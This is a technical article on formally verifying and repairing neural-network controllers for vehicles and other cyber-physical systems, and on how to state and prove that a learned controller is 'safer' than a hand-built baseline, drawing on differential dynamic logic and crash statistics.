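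The combination is safe whatever the network outputs. In every state of J, the wrapper either passes on an action that satisfies the monitor or brakes fully, which also satisfies it. The envelope allows the same acceleration, so the wrapper refines the envelope and the induction from the soundness theorem applies. For example, when the gap is 6.5 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, the two-neuron network brakes too weakly, at 3.35 metres per second squared. The wrapper brakes at 5 instead. After one cycle the gap is 5.725 metres, which is enough because stopping takes 5.625 metres.

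The argument requires every state that satisfies `J` to have a permitted action. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this a separate proof obligation, `J → ⟨ctrl⟩ true`, and shows that a computable fallback then exists. In the paper's train examples, the fallback is again full braking.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves that the guarantee can also cover training. Its method, Justified Speculative Control, offers the learner only actions that pass the monitor, so the learner explores without leaving the envelope. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm as long as the observed motion agrees with the differential equations. A second monitor checks this agreement after each cycle. If the motion disagrees, the learner may try any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer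 the verified ones.

### What the interventions cost

A fallback usually guarantees less than the controller it replaces was meant to achieve. In a case study by Eberhart and colleagues, a car must pull over and stop at a chosen spot. The preferred manoeuvre is proved to avoid collisions and reach the spot if the surrounding cars keep their speed. If one of them doesn't, a second manoeuvre takes over, which is proved only to avoid collisions.

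The shield also intervenes more often when the model is cautious. Suppose a train's brakes deliver an unknown fraction of the commanded 1 metre per second squared, and the engineer can rule out only values below one half. At 20 metres per second, the shield must reserve 400 metres for stopping, twice what a train with perfect brakes needs. Feng and colleagues let the shield tighten such bounds using measurements taken during the journey. If the measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 90 percent, the reserve shrinks to about 222 metres. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The designer fixes the total failure probability in advance, for example at one in a million.

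Ishii's October 2026 study of Autoware gives an idea of how often a monitor might intervene, although it concerns a hand-built steering and speed controller rather than a network. Ishii first proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle model follows waypoints within a given tolerance, then checked recorded simulations against the model's conditions. Each recorded stretch runs from a vehicle position to the next target.

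| Tolerance | Simulator | Start outside the proof's assumptions | No violation, target reached | Violation, target reached | Violation, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | simple | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | detailed | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | simple | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | simple | 9.4% | 84.6% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

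Every stretch that satisfied the monitor reached its target. But with the tightest position tolerance in the table, more than a quarter of the stretches contained a violation. With the loosest speed tolerance, three quarters of the stretches with violations still reached the target, so a fallback would have intervened in those unnecessarily. Ishii did not connect a fallback and left enforcement to future work.

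A project by HRL Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University had a network to protect. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, wanted to replace the path-following controller of an autonomous army vehicle. They call a state safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint with the right heading, and they proved two theorems in KeYmaera X:

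- A safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state.
- In every safe state, the vehicle has either arrived or has a safe steering action available for some positive time.

Together, the theorems ensure that the safety net always has an alternative action. The second theorem sets no minimum for how long an action stays safe, so the model assumes that the controller can react at any moment.

The first version of the envelope classified too many of the route planner's waypoints as infeasible, so the researchers relaxed the conditions and proved them again. Even then, the trained networks tended to drive more aggressively than the envelope allows. The safety net worked in a simulation with a simple vehicle model, but the real vehicle responded differently from that model. The researchers retrained the network on a more accurate model, which the proof doesn't cover, so the network drove the real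 vehicle without the safety net.

The testers still compared it with the existing controller. They reported that the network kept closer to the planned path and drove faster, but sometimes accelerated too aggressively, and they felt it was not sufficiently in control at high speed. These impressions are anecdotal, but they show that a network can be better than the existing controller in some respects and worse in others.

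### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining is meant to make interventions unnecessary. A verifier finds violations, and the engineer adds each one to the training data with a correct action and retrains the network. This repeats until the verifier finds no violations, and the network has no guarantee before then.

The loop can introduce new failures because every weight affects the output in many states. The following calculation, which does not come from a publication, shows this for the two-neuron network. Suppose retraining changes its closing-speed weight from 0.5 to 0.7 and its gap weight from −0.1 to −0.18. In the state where it braked too weakly before, the network now brakes at 4.43, which satisfies the monitor. At a gap of 96.2 metres and a closing speed of 31, the old network braked fully, but the new one brakes at only 4.38, and the monitor requires about 4.84. After one cycle,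 the gap is about 28 centimetres shorter than the distance the car needs to stop.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tried several forms of retraining on the cruise-control benchmark of Teuber and colleagues. One loop repeatedly used N³V to find violations and retrained the network to brake fully there. The training data also included the original network's safe decisions, to preserve its other behaviour. The loop produced verified networks after about half an hour on average, but it changed the output in 48 percent of the states. Such loops have no general guarantee of finishing.

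In another experiment, the researchers assumed that only the definition of a crash was known, not the braking condition. They rewarded the network for keeping its distance and evaluated it at ten points in each of five training runs. At every point, the network still crashed from some starting states near the edge of J.

Mitsch proposes including a numerical version of the monitor in the reward. It measures how far an action is from violating the monitor, so the network gets feedback long before a crash. This may reduce interventions, but the network still needs a proof or a shield.

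### Repairing only the faulty regions

A repair leaves most of the controller unchanged. REASSURE, a method for ReLU networks, adds a small network for each faulty region to correct the output there. Someone has to specify the correct output in advance. If a crash results from a decision several steps earlier, they first have to find that decision.

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, searches for it. The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The researchers use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent like other networks but consist of Boolean lookup tables with rounded inputs.

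ReachECO searches forward from the initial states, one control step at a time, computing boxes that contain every state the system can reach, including those it passes through between decisions. Because the action is constant in each cell, the analysis doesn't have to approximate the network. A box fails if the motion from it may enter an unsafe region or one from which a crash is already known to be unavoidable.

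For each failing box, ReachECO looks for a different action after which every possible next box also has a safe action. If it finds none, it searches backward, going back one step and looking for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Suppose a car that can brake at 100 metres per second squared is closing a 6-metre gap at 40 metres per second. It needs 8 metres to stop, so no action can prevent a collision. If it was coasting, the gap was 10 metres a tenth of a second earlier, and braking then would have prevented the collision.

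Correcting different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one action per cell that meets all the requirements, preferably one close to the original. The forward search then resumes at the earliest step affected by the change. If all boxes of one step lie within those of the step before, the system can never leave those boxes, so the guarantee covers unlimited time.

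Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated period, and that the procedure always ends with either such a controller or the answer "unknown". They also prove that ReachECO finds a repair if the search tries every action, the solver does not time out, and some controller on the same cells would pass the same analysis. The patch is a small circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the output there, leaving it bit-for-bit the same everywhere else.

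On the cruise-control benchmark, the five original controllers crashed in 12 to 33 percent of test runs. After repair, all five were guaranteed safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares the methods when they are given the exact braking condition. The last column gives the average change in the controller's output, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Type of controller | Verified afterwards | Time | States with changed output | Average change |
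|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | lookup tables | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining | lookup tables | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining with N³V | ReLU | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| N³V and REASSURE | ReLU | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |

Combining N³V with REASSURE made the smallest changes, but N³V cannot verify the patched network's architecture, so the combination's 88 seconds cover only the repair. The comparison is also uneven because the ReLU network started out safer than most of the lookup-table controllers. ReachECO's average change is no smaller than with N³V retraining, but ReachECO affects far fewer states.

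ReachECO can also work without the braking condition. Given only the definition of a crash and full braking as the alternative action, it took 19 seconds and changed 12.6 percent of the states, mostly near the edge of J.

The second benchmark is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with a speed limit that tightens near the dock. No entrant in a 2025 competition could verify the benchmark's full starting region. ReachECO verified three controllers trained for the study from a larger starting region through to docking, and each took 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no change and another needed changes in five cells. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of the test runs from that region before ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

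In the third benchmark, a car steers around two obstacles to a goal. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, because the boxes are larger than the sets of states the car can reach.

All three systems have at most four state variables, and the backward search takes a lot of computation when a mistake leads to a crash only many steps later. ReachECO also cannot repair the ReLU networks from the dL studies, because their output varies within every cell.

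### What a correction shows about the baseline

A shield can fall back on the hand-built baseline controller that the network was meant to replace. This requires a separate check that the baseline's action satisfies the monitor whenever the network's action does not. The army vehicle's existing controller, for example, did not always follow complex paths accurately.

If the baseline passes this check, the combination is as safe as the envelope, but it may be less safe than the baseline. An unpublished calculation illustrates this with the cruise control from the earlier braking example, where the gap is 50 metres and the closing speed is 20 metres per second. A baseline that brakes fully whenever the gap is closing keeps 10 metres. Suppose instead that a network coasts for as long as the monitor permits, with this baseline as the fallback and a cycle time of 0.1 seconds. The monitor accepts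 coasting at 50, 48, 46 and 44 metres and rejects it at 42. The baseline then takes over and prevents a crash, but only 2 metres remain. Both the shielded network and the baseline alone satisfy the contract.

A local repair allows a more exact comparison, but only between the new controller and the old one. Both choose the same action in every state outside the repaired cells. If the plant has no random disturbances, any run that makes no decision in a repaired cell is therefore identical under both controllers. Runs that do make a decision in one can diverge and later visit different states, so the list of changed cells does not by itself show that the change was an improvement. The new safety proof shows that none of the runs it covers ends in a crash. A network trained from scratch cannot be compared this way with a hand-built baseline, because the two may choose different actions almost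 everywhere.

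## What could "safer than the baseline" mean as a theorem?

The shielded cruise control in the last example satisfied the same contract as its baseline, but it came within 2 metres of the car in front, while the baseline kept 10 metres away. Most engineers would call the baseline safer. To prove that, they first have to express "safer" as a formula. At least five formulas are reasonable, and they can rank the same two controllers differently.

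In the formulas below, `net` sets the acceleration a to the network's output f(p, v), and `base` sets it to the baseline's output g(p, v). The examples use the cruise-control model, where a larger a means harder braking, and full braking is B = 5 metres per second squared. Arguments and calculations in this section without a named source do not come from a publication.

### Refinement

The strictest candidate requires that the network does only what the baseline may do:

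```
J → (net; plant)* ≤ (base; plant)*
```

This is a formula of differential refinement logic (dRL). In *Differential Refinement Logic* (2016), Loos and Platzer added ≤ to dL as an operator that can appear anywhere inside a larger formula. For example, `[γ](α ≤ β)` means that α refines β in every state that γ can reach. One of their rules uses this form to compare loops. If one cycle of the network's system refines one cycle of the baseline's system in every state the network's system can reach, then the network's whole loop refines the baseline's whole loop.

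Box properties carry over to the refining program, so a network that refines the baseline is at least as safe in every sense a box formula can express, including speed limits and minimum distances.

Loos and Platzer made a different comparison, between two models of the same controller. The event-triggered model assumes that the controller reacts at the exact moment when a car reaches a critical distance. This makes the proof easy, but a real controller would need continuous sensing to do it. In the time-triggered model, the controller reacts only every T seconds. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can accelerate at 2 and brake at 5 metres per second squared. The event-triggered car may accelerate until it is 40 metres from the wall. If T is one second, the time-triggered car must stop accelerating 69.4 metres away, because it can cover 21 metres before its next decision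 and then needs 48.4 metres to brake. With this earlier threshold, the time-triggered model refines the event-triggered one, so the event-triggered model's safety proof also applies to it.

The logic had no implementation until Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, added its core to KeYmaera X with about 300 lines of code. They also made the definition of refinement stricter. Under the original definition, x' = 1 and x' = 2 are equivalent because both reach the same positions, though at different times. Under the new one, they differ because the final state also records the rate of change. Prebet and Platzer also prove that refinement is decidable for a fragment of hybrid programs.

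*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses dRL to carry a safety proof over to a modified system. Some of its refinements hold in every state, some hold only under assumptions that are true at that point in the program, and some introduce auxiliary variables. One case study concerns ACAS X, whose safe region has two descriptions, one with quantifiers that is convenient for proofs and another that is quick to compute. They are equivalent only under the system's initial assumptions. Transferring the proof from one to the other took more than 200 proof commands by hand, and takes 16 with the new method. However, the method cannot directly prove that a change is safe if it adds behaviour to a safe system, and replacing a baseline with a network usually adds behaviour.

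A hand-built baseline normally computes exactly one action in each state, and a network can refine such a baseline only by copying it. Suppose the network's system reaches some gap p and speed v, makes a decision, and the run stops there, as the model permits. The clock c reads zero, and a holds the value f(p, v). If the baseline's system can end in the same state, its last decision must also have happened at this p and v, because no time has passed since then. Its acceleration is therefore g(p, v), so f(p, v) = g(p, v). This is true in every state the network can reach. (The baseline could also match the state by making no decision at all, but only if the run started there. Starting the clock at a value other than zero excludes this case.)

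Comparing only gaps and speeds, with the acceleration and clock hidden, does not help much. If the baseline always brakes fully, 2Bp − v² stays constant along its motion, and any other acceleration changes this quantity whenever v is nonzero. Refinement is more useful if the baseline permits a range of actions, such as any braking between 3 and 5 metres per second squared. The control envelope in VerSAILLE is a baseline of this kind.

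### More safe starting states

A network could also count as safer if it avoids a crash from every state from which the baseline does:

```
[(base; plant)*] p > 0  →  [(net; plant)*] p > 0
```

This is already a formula of ordinary dL. Platzer explains that a box formula is its own weakest precondition, meaning that it is true in exactly those states from which every run of the program ends in a state where the postcondition holds. The implication therefore compares two sets of starting states.

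Suppose the gap closes at 20 metres per second. A baseline that always brakes at 3 metres per second squared avoids a crash if the gap is more than 66.7 metres. A network that always brakes at 4 needs only 50 metres, so it is safe from every state from which the baseline is safe. A proof of strict improvement also needs a state from which only the network is safe, such as a gap of 60 metres.

There is a ceiling on such improvements. No controller can be safe from a state where a crash is unavoidable, so if the baseline is already safe from every other state, no network can be strictly safer in this sense. Differential game logic, another extension of dL, can express the ceiling:

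```
[((a := *; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ B))ᵈ; plant)*] p > 0
```

The raised d gives the choice of a to a player who wants to keep the gap open. The opponent decides how many cycles there are and how long each one lasts, up to T seconds. The formula is true in every state from which the first player has a winning strategy. It matters who controls the duration. In a variant of a car game that Platzer presents, the player who wants safety controls it and always wins by letting no time pass.

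In the cruise-control model, full braking keeps the gap at least as large as any other choice of `a` does, so the ceiling is the condition that quantifier elimination produced for full braking, `p > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ v² < 2Bp)`. A baseline that brakes fully whenever the gap is closing and otherwise coasts reaches this ceiling, and so does any network that is safe from all these states, even if it drives differently.

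This comparison can show few differences between verified controllers. If the baseline's contract is valid from all states in J, the left side of the implication is true there, so the implication reduces to the network's own contract. Two controllers that both satisfy that contract can differ in this comparison only outside J, in states where the gap is opening quickly. The comparison also treats all crashes alike, regardless of speed, and doesn't count a larger following distance as safer.

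### A better margin on matched runs

To measure such differences, one can start both systems in the same state and compare them whenever they reach the same gap. The formula needs two copies of the model, with index 1 for the network and index 2 for the baseline:

```
p₁ = p₂ ∧ v₁ = v₂  →
  [(net₁; plant₁)*; (base₂; plant₂)*]
    (p₁ = p₂ ∧ v₁ < 0 ∧ v₂ < 0  →  v₁ ≥ v₂)
```

Whenever the two gaps are equal and both are closing, the network's gap closes no faster than the baseline's. The program runs one system after the other, but Kolčák and colleagues show that this has the same effect as running them side by side, because the systems share no variables.

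This comparison can rank two controllers that both crash. If the gap is 50 metres and the closing speed is 20 metres per second, a baseline that brakes at 3 metres per second squared hits the front car at 10 metres per second. A network that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared hits it at about 7.1 metres per second.

Kolčák and colleagues developed their relational extension of dL to answer questions of this type from an industrial partner. Carmakers often sell one design in many variants, and an engineer may want to show that raising some parameter always makes the system less safe. Engineers can then focus their tests on the most extreme variant. Kolčák and colleagues distinguish this from refinement, which relates an abstract model to a more concrete one, because their comparison relates two concrete models.

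The formula above is too strict if the time between decisions can vary. Suppose a baseline coasts above a gap of 45 metres and otherwise brakes fully, with at most 0.1 seconds between decisions. In one run it decides at exactly 45 metres and brakes. In another it decides at 45.1 metres and coasts to 43.1. At that gap, the closing speed is about 19.5 metres per second in the first run and still 20 in the second. If this controller is used as both network and baseline, the formula is therefore false, which means the controller doesn't count as being as safe as itself. The comparison is meaningful only if both systems have the same decision times.

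Comparing two controllers also requires choosing which quantity to compare and where to compare it. For a car approaching an obstacle, a lower speed at the same position is safer. But in the highway model from the 2025 case study, the car in front may have to accelerate away from the one behind, so a lower speed is not always safer.

### Action dominance

A simpler comparison leaves out the motion and looks only at what the controllers do in the same state:

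```
∀p ∀v (J → f(p, v) ≥ g(p, v))
```

The network dominates the baseline if it brakes at least as hard in every state of J. The formula for this condition contains no differential equations or loops, so an open-loop verifier could check it if the baseline has a suitable form.

Often neither controller dominates the other, as with the two small networks from earlier sections. One brakes at a quarter of the closing speed, and the other also takes the gap into account. At a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the first brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and the second doesn't brake. At a gap of 6.5 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the first brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the second at 3.35.

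Dominance also requires that actions can be ordered from less to more cautious. Braking actions can be ordered this way, at least when the only danger is in front. For an airship steering around an obstacle, or an aircraft that can climb or descend, the safer direction depends on the situation.

### Lower expected harm

The four comparisons so far cover every run and do not consider how likely each one is. In everyday use, "safer" usually means less harm on average:

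```
E_D[harm under net]  ≤  E_D[harm under base]
```

Here D is a probability distribution over situations, and "harm" assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The result can depend heavily on D. For example, the larger highway network never crashed in test runs with ordinary traffic, but it crashed in almost all test runs with weak brakes and an emergency stop ahead.

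**Proofs with probabilities.** Platzer, in *Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Stochastic Hybrid Programs*, added chance to hybrid programs in three forms: random assignments, choices with fixed probabilities, and differential equations with random noise. A noisy equation has the form dx = b dt + σ dW, where b is the average motion, W is a continuous random walk, and σ controls its influence. The Lie derivative gains a second term for the noise:

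```
L(e) = Σᵢ bᵢ · ∂e/∂xᵢ  +  ½ · Σᵢⱼ (σσᵀ)ᵢⱼ · ∂²e/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ
```

The proof rule resembles the one for differential invariants. Suppose e ≥ 0 and L(e) ≤ 0 throughout a bounded domain, and e is at most λq at the start. Then the probability that e ever reaches λ is at most q, because e does not grow on average and so can climb from λq to λ in at most a fraction q of the runs.

The rule uses the highest value that e reaches during a run, not its average over time. Platzer justifies this by pointing out that nobody would call a car safe if it will probably crash on its first ride, even if its crash rate is low when averaged over its whole period of use.

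A comparison needs more than this rule provides. To prove that the network crashes less often than the baseline, one needs an upper bound for the network and a lower bound for the baseline, and the rule gives only upper bounds. They can also be far from the true values. In Platzer's example, a particle starts with x² + y² ≤ 1/3, a first step halves x, and the particle then moves according to

```
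dx = −x/2 dt − y dW,   dy = −y/2 dt + x dW
```

The rule shows that x² + y² reaches 1 with probability at most 1/3. The true probability is zero, because the effects of the noise cancel in x² + y² and the particle moves around a circle of constant radius. If the same rule gave a bound of 1/4 for another system, that system could still be more dangerous than this one.

Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021), in *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, report an apparent error in the argument that the original logic assigns a probability to every formula. The argument considers only rational stopping times, but some conditions are true only at an irrational time. For example, if x starts at 0 and grows at rate 1, x² = 2 is true only at time √2. They repair the definition and add choices that the program leaves open, but keep the original logic's single rule for noisy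 equations. In their version, a controller with no permitted action counts as a failure, so a designer can't prove it safe by accident.

Without a proof, one can compare safety statistically by counting crashes. The best-known current example compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. The taxis' software is far larger than the networks in this field, and the baseline is a population of people, but the same reasoning would apply to two controllers.

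Waymo reports that, over about 271 million miles without a human at the wheel through June 2026, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If crashes are independent and the human benchmark is exact, a 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury.

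The benchmark is inexact because researchers have to construct it. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built theirs from police reports and mileage data, matching vehicle type, road type and location. In its analysis of the first 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) compared its vehicles with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of fault.

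The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates, over roughly 50 million miles, as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. The overall reduction therefore depends on how many miles come from each city.

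The comparison also depends on how harm is measured. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that IIHS considers Waymo's data promising but narrow, and that an association of insurers also wants data on severity, causes and repair costs.

The number of miles needed to reach a conclusion depends on the size of the difference. Waymo's benchmark implies one serious crash per 4.7 million miles. The table shows roughly how many miles would establish an improvement at the 95 percent level. The calculation for the second column assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the rate in the second row is only an illustration.

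| Benchmark rate | Miles needed if no crash occurs | Miles needed if the true rate is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crash per 4.7 million miles | 14 million | 670 million |
| 1 crash per 100 million miles | 300 million | 14 billion |

Simulation can reduce this effort because both controllers can start from the same randomly chosen situations. Only runs with different outcomes provide evidence about which controller is better. If exactly five runs differ and the network does better in all five, chance alone would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time. The conclusion applies only to the simulated distribution of situations.

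### Which comparisons imply which

The table assumes that both controllers compute one action per state and decide at the same fixed times, and that the plant has no random disturbances. In the first row, however, the baseline may permit several actions per state.

| If this is true of the network | This follows | This does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| It refines the baseline | It is safe wherever the baseline is | Lower expected harm |
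| It is safe wherever the baseline is | Its crash probability is no higher, for any distribution of starting states | A lower speed at the same gap |
| It closes no faster at the same gap | Its collision speed is no higher if both crash | It is safe wherever the baseline is |
| It dominates the baseline's actions | It closes no faster at the same gap, if both react continuously | The same for sample-and-hold control |
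| Its expected harm is lower for one distribution | Nothing about individual starting states | Any of the other four |

Refinement doesn't guarantee lower expected harm, because a permissive baseline may usually choose cautious actions while a network that refines it may always choose the most aggressive action the baseline permits. If the baseline permits only one action per state, a network that refines it behaves identically, so neither is safer than the other.

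The converse of the second row also holds. If nothing during the run is random, a controller's crash probability is the probability of starting in a state from which it crashes. If only the network crashed from some state, it would have a higher crash probability than the baseline under a distribution that always starts there. The network is therefore safe from every state where the baseline is safe if and only if its crash probability is no higher than the baseline's for every distribution of starting states. A lower crash probability for a single distribution is a much weaker result, because a network can achieve it by preventing many common crashes while causing a few new ones.

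A lower speed at the same gap does not rule out a new crash, because the formula compares the two systems only at gaps they both reach. Suppose the baseline closes to 10 metres and then keeps that distance. A network that closes to 10 metres, waits a moment and then creeps forward into the other car still satisfies the formula.

For action dominance, sample-and-hold control makes a large difference. Suppose both controllers make a decision exactly once per second. The baseline brakes fully at gaps of 41 metres or less and otherwise coasts. The network does the same, except that it also brakes lightly, at 1 metre per second squared, when the gap exceeds 100 metres. It therefore brakes at least as hard as the baseline in every state. Both start with a gap of 101 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second:

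| Time | Baseline: gap, closing speed | Network: gap, closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 101 m, 20 m/s | 101 m, 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 81 m, 20 m/s | 81.5 m, 19 m/s |
| 2 s | 61 m, 20 m/s | 62.5 m, 19 m/s |
| 3 s | 41 m, 20 m/s, starts braking | 43.5 m, 19 m/s, still coasts |
| 4 s | 23.5 m, 15 m/s | 24.5 m, 19 m/s, starts braking |

The baseline stops closing in with 1 metre left. The network needs 36.1 metres to stop and has only 24.5, so it crashes. Its early braking led it to make its fourth decision just above the threshold. This cannot happen if the controllers react continuously, because the squared closing speed then falls by 2a per metre. At every gap, the more cautious controller has therefore lost at least as much speed as the other, provided the equations of motion have unique solutions.

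### Rules that require "at least as safe"

Most comparisons of this type in laws and standards concern overall harm. In railway engineering, the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new system's total risk to be no greater than that of a comparable existing system. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Because GAMAB compares total risk, a new system may be worse in one respect if it compensates elsewhere. Refinement or action dominance would not allow this.

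Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the government's safety principles. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. These baselines differ because actual traffic includes tired, drunk and distracted drivers. A system that was safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one would meet only the second aim.

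UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to a comparison of safe starting states. Its guidance uses a model of a competent and careful driver, with a fixed reaction delay and braking force, to determine which collisions are avoidable when another car cuts in. The automated system must avoid those collisions. None of these rules requires a mathematical proof, but Regulation No. 157 would be the easiest to turn into a theorem because its baseline is an explicit model.

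### Controllers that never move and baselines that crash

Most of these comparisons favour a controller that does nothing useful. In the cruise-control model, that controller always brakes fully. It is safe from every state from which safety is possible, it has the lowest closing speed at every gap, and it dominates every other controller. No controller has a lower crash probability. It also refines any baseline except one that sometimes requires a different action.

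A theorem about safety therefore needs a condition on performance next to it. The diamond formula `⟨(net; plant)*⟩ p ≤ 40` requires only that some run brings the gap down to 40 metres, and this run may depend on convenient decision times. A stronger condition adds a clock t that starts at zero and never resets:

```
[(net; plant, t' = 1)*] (t ≥ 60 → p ≤ 40)
```

After a minute, the gap must be at most 40 metres in every run. One could also require the network to be no slower than the baseline, or at most 10 percent slower. Crash statistics per mile already include a simple performance condition, because a parked car drives no miles and so has no crash rate.

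Beating a weak baseline also proves little. If the baseline crashes from every starting state, every network is trivially safe wherever the baseline is. If the baseline always brakes at 1 metre per second squared and the network always brakes at 2, the network needs half the distance to stop, has a lower speed at every gap, and dominates the baseline's actions. But with a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the network still hits the front car at about 14 metres per second, compared with 17 for the baseline. Full braking would have left a gap of 10 metres. The original ACAS X gave unsafe advice in some encounters, so a network could improve on it and still cause near collisions.

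The network therefore needs its own safety contract, whatever the comparison shows. Once both controllers satisfy the contract from every state in J, they have the same safe starting states inside J, so comparing those states shows no difference between them. Comparing their speeds at the same gap, or their actions in the same state, could still show a difference.

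## Can a neural network stand on one side of such a comparison?

A neural network can be one of the two controllers compared, because the part of the proof about motion does not involve its weights. The weights matter only through a condition on the network's outputs, which a separate tool can check. The control loop is harder to handle than the network, because after the first cycle the network and the baseline choose their actions in different states. Knowing which one brakes harder in the same state is then no longer enough to compare them.

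A classical theorem about differential equations removes this difficulty for controllers that react continuously. If a controller decides at intervals instead, the check has to cover pairs of states, and the plant must respond predictably to cautious control. Derivations and calculations below without a named source do not come from a publication.

### Where the network enters the proof

In the cruise-control model, the network appears only in the assignment `a := f(p, v)`. In the differential equations that apply between decisions, `a` is a constant, regardless of how its value was computed.

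This keeps the equations simple in the Sync rule, the proof rule that Kolčák and colleagues added to dL for comparing two continuous systems at matching points, such as the same position. The rule puts both systems on a common clock, a quantity that steadily increases in each of them. For two cars, the clock can be x, the distance by which the gap has shrunk since the start. While the gap is closing, v² changes at the rate 2va and x grows at the rate −v, so v² falls by 2a per metre. If the network's car holds a₁ and the baseline's car holds a₂, then

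```
d(v₁²)/dx = −2a₁        d(v₂²)/dx = −2a₂
```

If both cars start at the same speed and a₁ ≥ a₂, the differential invariant rule shows that the network's car is no faster than the other at any x until either car makes its next decision.

The argument fails at that decision. For example, suppose both cars start with a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, and the network brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the baseline brakes at 2. After 0.1 seconds, the network's car has a gap of 48.02 metres and a closing speed of 19.6 metres per second, while the baseline's car has a gap of 48.01 metres and a closing speed of 19.8. The next step of the proof has to compare f(48.02, −19.6) with g(48.01, −19.8). Action dominance requires f ≥ g only in the same state, so it does not cover this pair, and the two states can move further apart with every cycle.

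The Sync rule does not help with this step. Kolčák and colleagues implemented it for pairs of differential equations and for sequences of them with tests and choices in between, but not for loops. Their case studies include no control loops or neural networks.

### Controllers that react continuously

Now suppose that both controllers adjust the braking at every moment. Write w for the squared closing speed v², and treat f and g as functions of x and w. The two cars then follow

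```
dw₁/dx = −2f(x, w₁)        dw₂/dx = −2g(x, w₂)
```

The cars usually have different speeds at the same x, so dominance still does not compare their actions directly. But the network's car could become faster only by first matching the other car's speed at some x. At that x, both cars are in the same state, and the network brakes at least as hard as the other controller.

This argument leaves open what happens if both brake equally hard at the moment they draw level. The comparison theorem covers this case under one extra condition. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, state it for two differentiable functions h and z on an interval from 0 to T:

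```
If   h(0) ≥ z(0),   h' ≥ η(h, t)   and   z' = η(z, t),
then h(t) ≥ z(t) for every t in the interval.
```

The theorem also requires η to be locally Lipschitz in its first argument, which means that near every point there is a constant k such that η(r, t) and η(s, t) differ by at most k·|r − s|. The theorem fails without this condition. For example, let η(z) = 2√|z|. The constant function h = 0 satisfies h' = η(h), and z = t² satisfies z' = η(z) for t ≥ 0. Both start at 0, but z > h for every t > 0.

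Panja and Platzer turn the theorem into an axiom of dL. In the notation used here, with y for the variables of the original system and τ for time, it reads

```
h ≥ z ∧ LocLip(η) →
   ( [y' = F(y), τ' = 1 & Q] L(h) ≥ η(h, τ)
     → [y' = F(y), τ' = 1, z' = η(z, τ) & Q] h ≥ z )
```

They derive the axiom from the existing ones, so users don't have to trust anything new. The derivation introduces z as a differential ghost and shows that the difference h − z can shrink at most exponentially, so it never crosses zero, as in the Darboux rule. If η is a polynomial, quantifier elimination can decide the Lipschitz condition.

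To apply the theorem to the two cars, let the distance x play the part of time. Take h = w₂ for the baseline, z = w₁ for the network, and η(z, x) = −2f(x, z). Dominance gives

```
h' = −2g(x, h) ≥ −2f(x, h) = η(h, x)
```

so w₂ ≥ w₁ at every x. The network's car is never the faster one at the same gap.

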